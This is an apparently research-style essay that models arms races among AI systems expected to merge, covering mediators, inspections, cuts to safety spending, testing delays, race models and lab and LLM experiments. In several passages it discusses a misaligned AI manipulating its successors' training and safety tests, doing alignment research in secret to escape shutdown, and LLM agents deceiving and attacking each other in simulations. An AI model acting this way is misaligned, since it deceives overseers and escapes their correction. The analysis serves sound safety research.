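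Meirowitz and colleagues prove their result for a middle range of arming costs. With the values used here, that range is narrow, from about 0.082 to 0.099. The example therefore shows that talks can backfire, not that they usually would. Talks might also backfire for AI systems that negotiated well but armed in secret.

### A mediator who keeps secrets

A neutral mediator can reduce both arming and war in the same model. It speaks to each side separately, asks whether that side is armed, and then proposes a division. It has no money, army or secret source of information, and it tries only to settle the current dispute. It reduces arming and war by controlling how much each side learns about the other.

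In the example, when only one side is armed, the mediator usually proposes 0.64 for the armed side and 0.36 for the unarmed one, but about 9% of the time it proposes an equal split. When both are armed, it proposes an equal split about 16% of the time and otherwise lets the talks fail.

An armed side offered half the prize therefore cannot tell whether its rival is armed. Given how often the mediator makes this offer in each case, the rival has a 58% chance of being armed. Fighting would be worth 0.58 × 0.4 + 0.42 × 0.64, or about 0.5, so the armed side is willing to accept half.

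The mediator prevents some wars without giving an armed side more than it could expect from fighting. An unarmed side does better than before, because it sometimes gets half the prize from a stronger rival that would otherwise have taken 0.64 of it. Both effects make staying unarmed more attractive. Each side arms with probability of about 0.44, and the probability of war falls to about 0.17.

The mediator has to let most armed pairs fight, because otherwise an unarmed side would claim to be armed and demand more. Meirowitz and colleagues prove that no mediator without money or independent information could do better, even one told to discourage arming as well as make peace.

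Two AI systems might be able to build such a mediator themselves. They could write a simple program and inspect its code together to confirm that it would keep their answers secret and end the talks when the rules required it. A human mediator might find it hard to end the talks when the alternative was war.

However, the program works only if the sides rarely reach another deal after it stops mediating. The results of Meirowitz and colleagues hold if the chance of further negotiation is small, but not if it is large. If AI systems bargained well enough to settle every dispute immediately, they would have no reason to fear the program's threat to stop mediating. An unarmed side could then safely claim to be armed, and the incentive to stay unarmed would weaken.

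### If AI systems can inspect each other

The model depends on each side's arming decision being secret. If two sides expected never to fight, each could save money by secretly staying unarmed, so neither would arm unless some risk of war remained. Visible weapons, by contrast, can deter a rival without being used. Meirowitz and colleagues leave open whether spying or inspections would lead to more arming or less.

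A simple extension of the example suggests that the timing of an inspection matters a great deal. Suppose that the two sides arm in secret but know that a full inspection will reveal everything before they negotiate. They will never fight, because both know what each could get from a war. But arming now always gains a side 0.14 and uses up 0.09, so both arm. Each nets 0.41, slightly less than it would get without talks or inspections. As in the earlier models with visible arms, both sides waste resources on arming even though they never fight.

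If each side can inspect the other's plans before arming, and can make its own plans depend on what it finds, neither has to arm. The programs that simulate each other can do this, and so can two AI systems that are ready to merge when they first meet.

| What the sides can do | Chance that each side arms | Chance of war | Each side nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm in secret, with no talks | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
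| Arm in secret, with talks that prevent one in seven wars between armed sides | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Arm in secret, with a mediator | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Inspect each other after arming | 1 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Inspect each other before arming, with binding plans | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

AI systems might be easier to inspect than armies, because they could hand over copies of their own code and records. But partial inspection may not solve the problem with talks, because the results of Meirowitz and colleagues still hold when each side knows some, but not all, of the other's strength.

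They also hold if arming means investing in research that may fail. Each side's investment can then be public, as long as the other side cannot tell whether the research has worked. Two AI systems could be in this position if each could count the other's chips but did not know whether the other had used them to find a new way to break into its computers.

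## What the race does to safety work and deployment

So far, we have assumed that the aligned side's AI reliably pursues what its humans want. In reality, its developers would have to make it do so through safety research, testing, human oversight and slow deployment. These all take time and compute that the side could use for arming. But if they skip these steps, their AI may be misaligned. It would then bargain for its own goals, and its share of the merged system would be worth nothing to the developers.

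### How much safety to give up

Suppose the aligned side and a misaligned rival have equal resources and will split 100 units according to their power. The rival puts all its resources into arming. The aligned side puts a fraction s, up to one half, into safety and the rest into arming. The aligned side's AI is actually aligned with probability 0.5 + s, which ranges from 50% with no safety spending to 100% when half its resources go to safety.

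The humans' expected gain is the prize, times the chance that their AI is aligned, times its share:

100 × (0.5 + s) × (1 − s)^m / ((1 − s)^m + 1)

where m is decisiveness. If m is 1, a side's odds are proportional to what it has left for arming, and the best s is about 0.42. The AI is then aligned 92% of the time and gets 37% of the prize, so the humans can expect about 34 units. Without any safety spending, they could expect only 25.

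If m is 3, the odds are proportional to the cube of what each side has left. Spending 42% on safety would now cut the aligned side's share to 16%, so the best amount to spend falls to about 7%. That leaves a 43% chance that the AI is misaligned, and the humans expect barely more than if they had ignored safety. If m is 4 or more, they do best to spend nothing on safety.

If the two sides have already fixed their shares, the aligned side loses nothing in the bargaining by spending on safety, so it spends the full half on safety.

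| How the merger divides the 100 units | Spent on safety | Chance the AI is aligned | Its share | Humans expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equal shares | 50% | 100% | 50% | 50 |
| By power, decisiveness 1 | 42% | 92% | 37% | 34 |
| By power, decisiveness 2 | 18% | 68% | 40% | 27 |
| By power, decisiveness 3 | 7% | 57% | 45% | 25 |
| By power, decisiveness 4 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 25 |

Decisiveness therefore determines how much the aligned side cuts safety, at least when the two sides have equal resources. A stronger side can spend more on safety. At a decisiveness of 3, the aligned side would spend 7% on safety if the two had equal resources, 32% if it had twice its rival's, and nothing if it had half.

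The numbers are invented, and the model leaves out several things that would favour safety. The first safety measures probably do more good than later ones, so a side would keep some of them even in a very decisive race. Some safety research also makes an AI more useful, and generals may not want to rely on a system they can't trust. The model also treats a misaligned AI as merely worthless to its makers, when it might kill them. On the other hand, alignment may remain uncertain however much a side spends.

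### Shorter testing

Testing takes time as well as compute, and a delay matters more when progress is fast. Suppose two equal systems double in capability every nine months, and one side delays each new version by three months to test it. Its rival is then about 1.26 times as capable. The cautious side's share falls from 50% to 44% if decisiveness is 1, and to 33% if it is 3.

With a decisiveness of 1, the tests are worth the delay if they raise the chance of alignment from 80% to about 90%. With a decisiveness of 3, they must raise it from 60% to 90%. If capability doubled every three months instead, the same delay would leave the cautious side with 11% of the prize. Testing could then be worth the delay only if the AI had less than a 22% chance of being aligned without it.

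Developers can shorten the delay by using a new system for their own research while they are still testing it. This creates another danger, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes. An AI system that does much of the work inside an AI company could manipulate both the training of its successors and the evidence about whether they are safe. People at the company might then approve a misaligned successor because the tests looked good.

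### Handing over factories and weapons

An AI system that runs factories or weapons without waiting for human approval can act faster. Suppose this makes its side 25% stronger than a previously equal rival. If decisiveness is 1, the side's share rises from 50% to 56%, and its humans might accept a risk of up to 10% that the AI turns against them in exchange for that gain. If decisiveness is 3, the share rises to 66%, and they might accept a risk of up to 24%.

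If the rival makes the same change, the shares go back to 50% and the humans have taken the risk without gaining anything. The change would still be hard to reverse, because a side that took back control on its own would become the weaker one. An agreement to keep humans in charge of weapons would help both sides only if each could check that the other was obeying it.

### Damage to the environment

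An all-out build-up of power stations, factories and data centres could pollute the air and water and heat the planet. A misaligned system might not care, as long as its machines kept working. Suppose that every unit of arming, by either side, does damage that the aligned side minds as much as losing half a unit, and that its rival doesn't mind. With a decisiveness of 1, the aligned side then puts only 16 units into arming, while the rival puts in 24. The aligned side gets 40 units from the merger but nets only 4 after its arming and the 20 units of damage are subtracted, compared with 25 when arming did no damage. The rival nets 36.

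The damage could also be deadly. One participant in an online discussion imagined a race in which energy production heats the Earth so much that people can survive only in huge shelters. An AI that gave humans perhaps a millionth of its concern might save them if that took few resources, but not if it meant falling behind in the race. The same participant was optimistic that AI systems would coordinate before things went that far.

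### Whether misaligned systems face the same problem

A misaligned system may also need to build more capable successors, and it could fail to pass its goals on to them. Gatlen expects advanced AIs to distrust the successors they build. If the rival in the safety-spending model has this problem too, it can no longer put all its resources into arming.

Suppose the same formula applies to the misaligned side as to the aligned side, so that its successor shares its goals with a probability of 0.5 plus the fraction it spends on safety. With a decisiveness of 3, each side then spends 10% on safety. The humans can expect 30 units instead of 25, because they can spend more on safety without falling behind. With a decisiveness of 1, each side spends half, and the humans can expect 50 units instead of 34.

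The aligned side might have the harder task, though, because it has to succeed twice. Humans must first align their AI, and that AI must then align its successor. If each step works 90% of the time, both work only 81% of the time. A misaligned system already has its own goals, so it needs only the second step. It could also postpone that step by running more copies of itself.

A misaligned system that expects humans to shut it down also has little to lose, so it might prefer a successor with a 30% chance of sharing its goals to no successor at all. But if humans still control it, it has to do its alignment research in secret, which would probably slow it down and leave it with fewer chips for experiments.

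### Whether a controllable AI could merge

Keeping an AI corrigible makes its mistakes less dangerous but may also prevent it from merging. Wei Dai raised this problem in 2019 in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, and thought it could arise even between two corrigible AIs if they were corrigible in different ways, for instance if they answered to different people.

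The difficulty is deciding who controls the successor. If the aligned side's humans can alter it, the other side has to trust them not to erase its goals. If nobody can alter it, the humans can't fix mistakes in its design.

Suppose the two sides would otherwise split 100 units equally, but the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the humans will use their control to take everything. A share of 50 units is then worth only 40 to the rival. It would need 62.5 units to make up for the risk, which leaves 37.5 for the humans. Even if the humans never intended to break the deal, they would lose 12.5 units because they could not prove their intentions.

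Several readers doubted that AIs would merge as easily as Dai expected. One pointed out that police can find a person who breaks a contract, because people have bodies, while a program that can copy itself anywhere could more easily escape punishment. Another compared AIs to organisms, which can sometimes do better by taking the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure it is mutual. He also expected AI designers to explore many more kinds of minds than evolution has, including some much better at coordinating than humans.

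Another reply was that AIs would get better at cooperating gradually, as human societies have. Corrigible systems would then lose little at first, and their developers would have time to look for a solution.

The sides could avoid the problem by dividing resources without combining their goals, as Elara-3 and its rivals do in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The humans could then keep control of their own AI and its share, but they would lose some advantages of a full merger, such as using every resource where it is most productive. Alternatively, the humans could inspect a joint successor and then give up control of it, but they could not correct anything the inspection missed.

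### The first AI race model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled the trade-off between safety and speed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), six years before Dai's post. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned capability between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The probability that its AI works safely equals the team's safety level; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster.

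A low μ means teams differ little in capability, so cutting safety is a good way to win. The model also includes enmity, e, which is 0 if a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, n teams each choose a safety level of μ/(e × n), capped at 1.

If μ and the enmity e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 50% and five teams choose 20%. Halving the enmity between two teams makes both choose full safety. A merger that gave every team the same share whoever finished first would reduce e to zero, so the teams would have no reason to cut safety. This matches the result for fixed shares in the safety-spending model.

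More information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, there is no risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if all capabilities are public. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity level, e, so it takes big risks only if another team is close behind.

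### Later race models

Later models changed who bears the risk and what safety requires. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful developers spend resources on safety and move more slowly, but the harm from carelessness falls only on the careless developer. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) allows safety to require more resources as performance improves. A side that used extra chips to make its AI more capable might then need still more chips to keep it as safe as before.

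The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) is closer to the safety-spending model, since firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and a disaster becomes more likely. Firms may keep racing even when they expect AGI to do more harm than good because, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

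*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tests how much decisiveness matters. In its model, three companies choose how much compute to spend on making AI more capable, while safety research gets a fixed 5%. Moving slowly gives that research more time to reduce the danger, but finishing earlier gives a company a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A parameter similar to decisiveness sets how much finishing earlier improves that chance.

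| How decisive an early finish is | Compute spent on capability research | Time to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Baseline | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Twice the baseline | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan took the baseline's 18 months and 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so the table shows the direction of the effect and is not a forecast. The result agrees with the safety-spending model, although here the companies sacrifice safety by moving faster rather than by giving safety research a smaller share of compute.

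Requiring companies to use more compute for safety can also encourage racing. If every company in Gan's model has to use 25% of its compute for safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't respond by moving compute from serving customers to capability research, which raises the share used for that research from 50% to 75%, all the compute they have left.

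These models differ on how much good one careful company can do. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, when one company almost stops capability research, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, compared with 6% if all three almost stop. In a race before a merger, one side's caution would probably do even less good if its rival were a misaligned AI that didn't mind a disaster for humans.

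*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers two countries that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause. Both race if they are nearly equal and fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe. If the leader is far enough ahead, it may pause while the other country races to overtake it. If both consider a catastrophe bad enough, each does best by pausing, whatever the other does.

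In some newer models, secrecy has the opposite effect from the one Armstrong and colleagues found. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time. A disaster becomes possible when the leading AI gets too far ahead of safety research. Suppose advancing together at full speed would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and safety research can keep up with half that speed. If going faster than that brings a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year, both firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety research.

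Even so, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Holding back is harder when firms can hide new capabilities, because one can then build a large lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong's model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other, so they can use openness only to see when cutting safety would benefit them. Two AI systems that expected to merge could probably react to each other, so openness is more likely to help them.

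### How competition has changed safety commitments

AI companies have already weakened some safety commitments because of competition. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a policy in which it promised to pause development or delay new models if its safety measures fell behind. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said there was little sense in making such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

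The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also promises to follow some of the stricter industry-wide recommendations if it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. But thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

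OpenAI's safety framework lets the company lower its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system first, according to The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026). An outside review found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols, according to NPR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). Competition also affects what companies work on. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, and the company moved resources away from planned products to respond faster.

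Governments have used competition between countries as a reason to loosen rules. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe how President Trump cancelled an order that required AI companies to report basic safety information. Six months later, the White House published a plan, "Winning the Race", that called for removing barriers to innovation. Arbel and Tokson think the race with China isn't worth running.

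The motives in all these cases were commercial or national, and nobody was preparing for a merger between AI systems. The cases support the claim that developers give up safety commitments when they fear falling behind, but they can't show how much an expected merger would add to that fear. A merger might also fix each party's share permanently, whereas a company that loses a commercial race can try again with its next product.

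Companies have sometimes delayed or cancelled releases. Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026). OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in September 2026 because of safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

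These decisions show that companies sometimes hold back despite competition. But a company that delays a release mainly gives up sales, and it can keep using the model for its own research. In a race before a merger, a side would also have to limit what its AI could do in private, and its rival might be unable to tell that it had.

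## Evidence from experiments, mergers and AI agents

Economists have tested several of the models above by paying students to play them as games. In the games closest to an AI merger, each player chooses how much to arm, knowing that arms will affect how the prize is later divided. Players waste much of the prize, roughly as theory predicts, but theory predicts less reliably when they will fight.

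### Dividing effort between work and fighting

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, ran 24 sessions with 279 people. Two players each divided a stock of effort between production and fighting. Their output went into a common pool, which they shared according to a contest function of their fighting effort. Players could collect a share without winning a war, so the game resembles a merger in which each side's share equals its odds of winning one. Abbink, in *Laboratory Experiments on Conflict*, a survey of the field, counts this study as the first presented as an experiment on conflict.

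The game had twelve versions, which differed in how equal the players were, whether they kept the same partner, and whether decisiveness was 1 or 4. If two players start with 50 units each, theory predicts that each will put 25 into fighting when decisiveness is 1 and 40 when it is 4. Players fought more when decisiveness was higher. Overall, they fought slightly less than theory predicts, but their choices were much closer to the prediction than to full cooperation. Players who kept the same partner cooperated somewhat more, which Durham and colleagues think may show that they were learning to trust each other.

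The experiment also tested whether poorer players catch up by fighting. If one player has 70 units, the other has 30, and decisiveness is 1, each does best by putting 25 into fighting, and they split the remaining 50 equally. If decisiveness is 4, the poorer player does best by putting in all 30 of its units. The richer one then puts in about 38 and gets 71% of what is left. In the experiment, poorer players generally gained ground when the theory predicted they would, but they held some units back when they should have put everything into fighting.

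For AI systems, this suggests that a weaker side may have more to gain from grabbing than a stronger one, at least while it has enough resources to match its rival. It would gain only in relative terms, though. The player who started with 30 units ends up with 25, less than it would have had if both had kept what they produced.

### When players can settle or fight

*The Costs of Conflict*, by Smith, Houser and colleagues, describes the closest laboratory match to arming before a merger. The researchers paired 108 students to compete for a resource worth 100 points per round. Each player bought up to five units of arms and saw how many the other had bought. The two could then split the resource in proportion to their arms, or either could force a fight for all of it. Each unit of arms improved a player's odds of winning a fight.

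The choice to settle or fight carried over to every later round, and a match lasted four rounds on average. Players who settled had to pay for their arms again each round. After a fight, the loser got nothing more and the winner no longer needed arms. In one version, a fight destroyed 10 points of the resource every round for each unit of arms that either side had bought. In the other, it destroyed 10 points every round regardless of how many arms they had bought.

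| Damage from a fight | Price per unit of arms | Predicted units per player | Average units bought | Players choosing to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with arms | 10 | 2 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| Rises with arms | 30 | 1 | 1.99 | 55% |
| Fixed | 10 | 5 | 3.85 | 72.4% |
| Fixed | 30 | 3 | 2.65 | 69% |

Theory predicts peace only in the first row, which did have the fewest fights. Even there, players bought about one more unit of arms than predicted. Two players who bought three units each and settled could expect 80 points each over four rounds, compared with 200 if neither had armed.

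The results support the idea that people arm heavily when arms determine a peaceful division, and that more destructive weapons make them more willing to settle. The rates of fighting probably don't carry over to a merger. Only a fight ended the arming in this game, which gave players a reason to fight that merging AI systems would lack, because a merger would also end the arming. The experiment also rounded negative earnings in a match up to zero, so players who had bought expensive arms risked less by fighting.

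In Clarke and Sopher's *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (2017), 107 subjects divided a few units between defence and a joint pie, so arming left less to share. The experimenters added one unit to the pie, and the players then demanded shares of it. If the demands added up to more than the pie, either player could concede. If neither did, a lottery weighted by the units they had put into defence gave one of them the whole pie.

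With five units each and a decisiveness of 1, players put an average of 3.33 units into defence, close to the predicted 3. Together they used up about 60% of what they could have shared. Clarke and Sopher say their subjects overinvested in defence, but the difference from the prediction in this version was not statistically significant. In another version, decisiveness was higher, so an extra unit of defence improved the odds by more. Theory predicts that each player will then put 4 units into defence, but the average barely changed, at 3.28. This is evidence against a strong effect of decisiveness, although players could choose only whole units, and the second formula was so complicated that the experimenters had to change their instructions.

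When one player had seven units and the other had three, the richer one spent about twice as much on defence and earned more. Many of the poorer players did not spend all their units on defence, although in theory they should have. The poorer player therefore did not catch up, unlike in the experiment by Durham and colleagues, where it often did.

Players also avoided the lottery in 40% of rounds, although theory predicts that they never would. A player who expects 2.5 units from the lottery should refuse a guaranteed 2, but some accepted such offers. Clarke and Sopher suspected that players disliked risk or were being generous, but those who chose safer gambles in a separate test were no more likely to compromise.

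### Whether expecting a settlement increases arming

In the earlier example, each side arms to 25 units if it expects a merger with shares equal to the odds of winning a war, but only to 15 if it expects a war that destroys 40% of the prize. Neither Smith and colleagues nor Clarke and Sopher ran a version of their games without a settlement option, so they couldn't directly test whether expecting a settlement increases arming.

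In the experiment in *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020), two players compete for a prize of 100 points, and a player who exerts effort e pays e²/100 points. In one contest, effort raises a player's chance of winning the whole prize, as arms do in a war. In another, the players share the prize in proportion to their performance, as in a split by power. Neither contest destroys anything, so theory predicts the same effort in both.

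In practice, players put more effort into the lottery than into the contest with a shared prize. They exceeded the predicted effort in both, but sharing the prize reduced the excess and left them with more points. One reason for the excess may be that some people enjoy winning, since players who scored higher on a separate test of this put in more effort. Players who disliked risk put in less.

If AI systems behaved the same way, they would arm less when they expected a peaceful split than when they expected a war that was worth as much to them. But a real war would destroy part of the prize, which would reduce the incentive to arm for it. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger.

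In a third contest, the best performer always won everything. Theory predicts the most effort in this contest. When luck has only a small influence on performance, each player is predicted to exert an effort of about 71 and give up 50 points for it, so that together they use up the entire prize. The players did put in more effort than in the other contests. This supports the prediction that higher decisiveness makes the race worse, and is a reason to avoid a merger in which a tiny lead decides everything.

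People sometimes reject deals that would leave both sides better off. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, one player could pay the other to avoid a contest. Binding payments reduced conflict, but 30% of the people who received a binding offer turned it down. Non-binding payments reduced conflict less, but theory predicts that they would not reduce it at all.

Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, found that unequal strength made conflict more likely when players chose their own demands, but not when an outside mediator proposed the division. Unequal players who chose their own demands found it harder to guess what the other would accept. Two AI systems of very different strength might have the same trouble if they had no agreed rule for setting the weights.

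### Longer futures and shifting power

McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, tested whether people fight more when they expect to interact for longer. The 72 subjects played in pairs and chose whether to settle or fight, but not how much to arm. They chose once, at the start of a match, and their choice held for any later rounds. If both settled, they split 100 points equally in each round and each spent 30 on arms. If either chose to fight, the fight destroyed 30 points in the first round. The winner then collected 100 points in every later round without spending anything on arms, while the loser got nothing.

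| Chance of another round | Each expects from settling | Each expects from fighting | Players choosing to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% |

People chose to fight much more often when there might be later rounds, as theory predicts. But about a third of choices went against the players' financial interest even in the last row, where fighting paid nearly twice as much.

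A long future favours war over an armed truce because war ends the arms race, but a binding merger between patient AI systems would end it too. Suppose the players in the last row could buy arms once, merge, and then share 100 points equally in each round with no further arming. Each would expect 4 × 50 − 30 = 170 points, which is better than the 155 from fighting.

Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* tested the preventive-war model described earlier, also with 72 subjects. In each round, one player offered the other part of a resource worth 1 unit. The second player could accept or start a war, which subtracted 0.2 units from each side and gave the winner the whole resource from then on. The second player had a 70% chance of winning a war in the first round, but only a 30% chance in later rounds.

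If the chance of another round is 0.7, the second player expects 2.13 units from an immediate war and at most 1.56 from peace, so it should reject any first offer. If the chance is 0.3, it expects 0.8 units from war and up to 1.07 from peace, so it should accept an offer of at least 0.73.

After some practice, players rejected 63% of first offers in the game with the longer future and 51% in the game with the shorter one. The difference could easily be partly luck (p = 0.08). It was larger and clearer among offers of at least 0.7, where the rates were 61% and 35%. Many rejections in the shorter game had little to do with a coming shift in power, because the average offer was 0.63, less than a player could expect from war.

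The overall difference did not appear in the first half of the experiment, before the players had practised. Tingley's results therefore show that people can learn to attack before they become weaker, but not that they see the danger immediately. The game also imposed the shift in power, so the experiment did not test whether players would race to cause one.

### First strikes, revenge and groups

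In *Arms Races and Conflict* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2021), players could buy weapons over several rounds while they earned money from a task. Whoever had more weapons could pay to strike, which destroyed nearly all of the victim's ability to earn and prevented retaliation. Equal power helped to keep the peace. Hiding the weapons also strengthened deterrence, perhaps because players who can't see a rival's weapons can't be sure of having more. The inspections discussed earlier might therefore weaken deterrence if they happen after both sides have armed but before either is bound to a deal.

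Lacomba, Lagos and colleagues found that players sometimes put less effort into fighting when the loser could destroy resources before the winner took them. Players also fought considerably less when they played repeatedly with the same people. Some groups stopped fighting altogether, but often only after a costly early conflict.

An experiment by Carter and Anderton, described by Abbink, looked at the balance between attack and defence. One player fortified its property, then the other decided how much to invest in stealing it. In theory, the second player should invest nothing when attacks are ineffective, everything when they are moderately effective, and only part of its resources when they are very effective. More than half of the choices matched the theory exactly, and by the end over two thirds did.

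Less structured games have less predictable results. In experiments by Powell and Wilson, six players could attack one another at any moment, and the groups kept between 14% and 71% of what they could have earned. A follow-up allowed players to form alliances and pool their strength, but this made no significant difference to total earnings. The follow-up had few groups and their results varied widely, so it could easily have missed an effect. It is weak evidence on whether coalitions of AI systems would reduce waste or add to it.

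### Borrowing before a municipal merger

Some local governments have known months or years in advance that they would merge. Many of them borrowed or spent more before the merger, because taxpayers across the whole merged municipality would have to repay the debt.

Suppose a town with 10% of the taxpayers in a future merged municipality borrows 100 units to build a swimming pool. Its residents get the pool but will repay only 10 units. A town with 90% of the taxpayers would repay 90, so it has much less reason to borrow. Björn Tyrefors Hinnerich compared Swedish municipalities facing different such incentives before the compulsory mergers of the early 1970s and found that they free-rode on their future partners by taking on debt.

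Tuukka Saarimaa and Janne Tukiainen found the same pattern in Finland, where the mergers were voluntary. Municipalities with more to gain from free-riding took on more debt and used more of their cash reserves between the decision to merge and the merger. Studies of Denmark's 2007 reform, which reduced the number of municipalities from 271 to 98, also found extra spending before the mergers.

These municipalities were passing costs to a common budget. The spending did not increase their weight in the new government, since a town that built a swimming pool gained no voters. Naval limits based on existing fleets are a closer match in that respect, because the ships a country already had affected its later share.

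Still, AI systems might behave like the municipalities even if they had fixed their weights in advance. Suppose two systems have agreed to equal shares of everything they transfer to their successor. If one spends 10 units on its own goals before the transfer, its share falls by only 5 units, and its rival's share falls by the other 5. Each would want to inspect the other's spending until the transfer was complete, or to deduct what each had spent from its share.

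### Fishing before a reserve closed

Fishing fleets in the Phoenix Islands, part of the Pacific nation of Kiribati, more than doubled their fishing effort once they learned that a ban was likely. McDermott and colleagues (2018), in *The Blue Paradox*, used satellite data to track fishing there before a large marine reserve closed to commercial boats in 2015. The extra fishing was equivalent to about a year and a half of the fishing that the ban would later prevent.

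The fleets wanted to catch fish while they still could. A larger catch did not entitle them to a larger quota afterwards, so they too were not trying to gain weight in a later agreement. Their behaviour is closer to a race for asteroids or other unclaimed resources before a treaty closes them off. It shows that announcing a restriction well in advance can cause some of the damage the restriction is meant to prevent.

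### Contests between language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight imaginary countries in a simulation where they could trade, negotiate, arm or attack. They tested GPT-4, an early version of GPT-4 without safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated conflicts at times, and they tended to get into arms races.

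*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) placed models in a simulated world where each agent needed energy to stay alive. Agents could gather energy, share it, reproduce or attack one another. When resources were plentiful, they often shared. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked over 80% of the time. Models including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed other agents for their resources.

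In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models often tried to deceive each other about what they would do next. Threats led to counter-threats more often than to concessions, and no model gave in completely, even when it was losing.

The power that models acquired in these three experiments did not affect any later division. An agent that took energy could live longer, and a country that armed could fight better, but neither gained a larger weight in a joint successor. The experiments therefore show that models can compete aggressively in some settings, but not that they would grab resources to get better terms in a merger.

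Researchers could test that directly by having language models play the game from Smith and colleagues and changing only the rule for dividing the prize. If the models armed more when the prize was split by power than when it was split equally, they would at least be responding to the incentive. A second version could test whether the models would avoid arming if they could agree on shares first.

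### How far the evidence applies to advanced AI

The laboratory games create incentives like those AI systems would face before a merger, but the players were students competing for about $20, who may enjoy winning, act generously or misunderstand the rules. An advanced AI system might calculate its best choice without practice, in which case the theory would predict its behavior more accurately than people's. Or it might try to avoid a wasteful race by seeking a binding deal, which most of these games did not allow.

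Experience could push behaviour either way. Tingley's players moved closer to what theory predicts as they practised, while players who kept the same partner in the experiment by Durham and colleagues became slightly more cooperative. A merger would happen only once, so each AI system would have to learn how the other behaves through reasoning, simulations or dealings on other matters.

The municipal evidence comes from real organisations with much more at stake, and it covers both voluntary and compulsory mergers. It is good evidence that partners may exploit each other between agreeing to merge and merging. It can't show how much they would spend to gain a larger weight, because the weights didn't depend on their spending. The fishing evidence has the same limitation, and the fleets also had no future partner to bargain with.

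Language models are the closest to advanced AI in how they work, but the models in these studies are well behind the best available in December 2026. They were also playing roles that researchers had written for them. A model that starts a nuclear war in a game may be imitating stories about such wars in its training data, and a model that cooperates may do so because it detects that it is being tested.

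## Agreeing on shares before power is known

Each side arms because a stronger position brings it a larger share. If the two sides fix part of the division before they arm, they have less to compete for. Suppose they agree to divide a fraction f of the 100 units equally and to split the rest by their odds of winning a war. This is the earlier formula with a weight of 1 − f on power, so each side puts 25(1 − f) units into arms and nets 25 + 25f.

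| Part of the prize divided equally in advance | Arming by each side | Each side nets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 |
| 25% | 18.75 | 31.25 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 80% | 5 | 45 |
| All | 0 | 50 |

The sides can benefit without agreeing on everything. Each side gains 2.5 units for every 10 units they take out of dispute, so they could start with whatever is easiest to divide, such as distant galaxies, and argue about Earth later. They also don't have to divide the agreed part equally. A 60–40 split reduces arming just as much as an equal one, as long as arming can't change the split.

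An agreement saves more when there are more sides. For every 10 units they take out of dispute, two sides save 5 in total and ten equal sides save 9.

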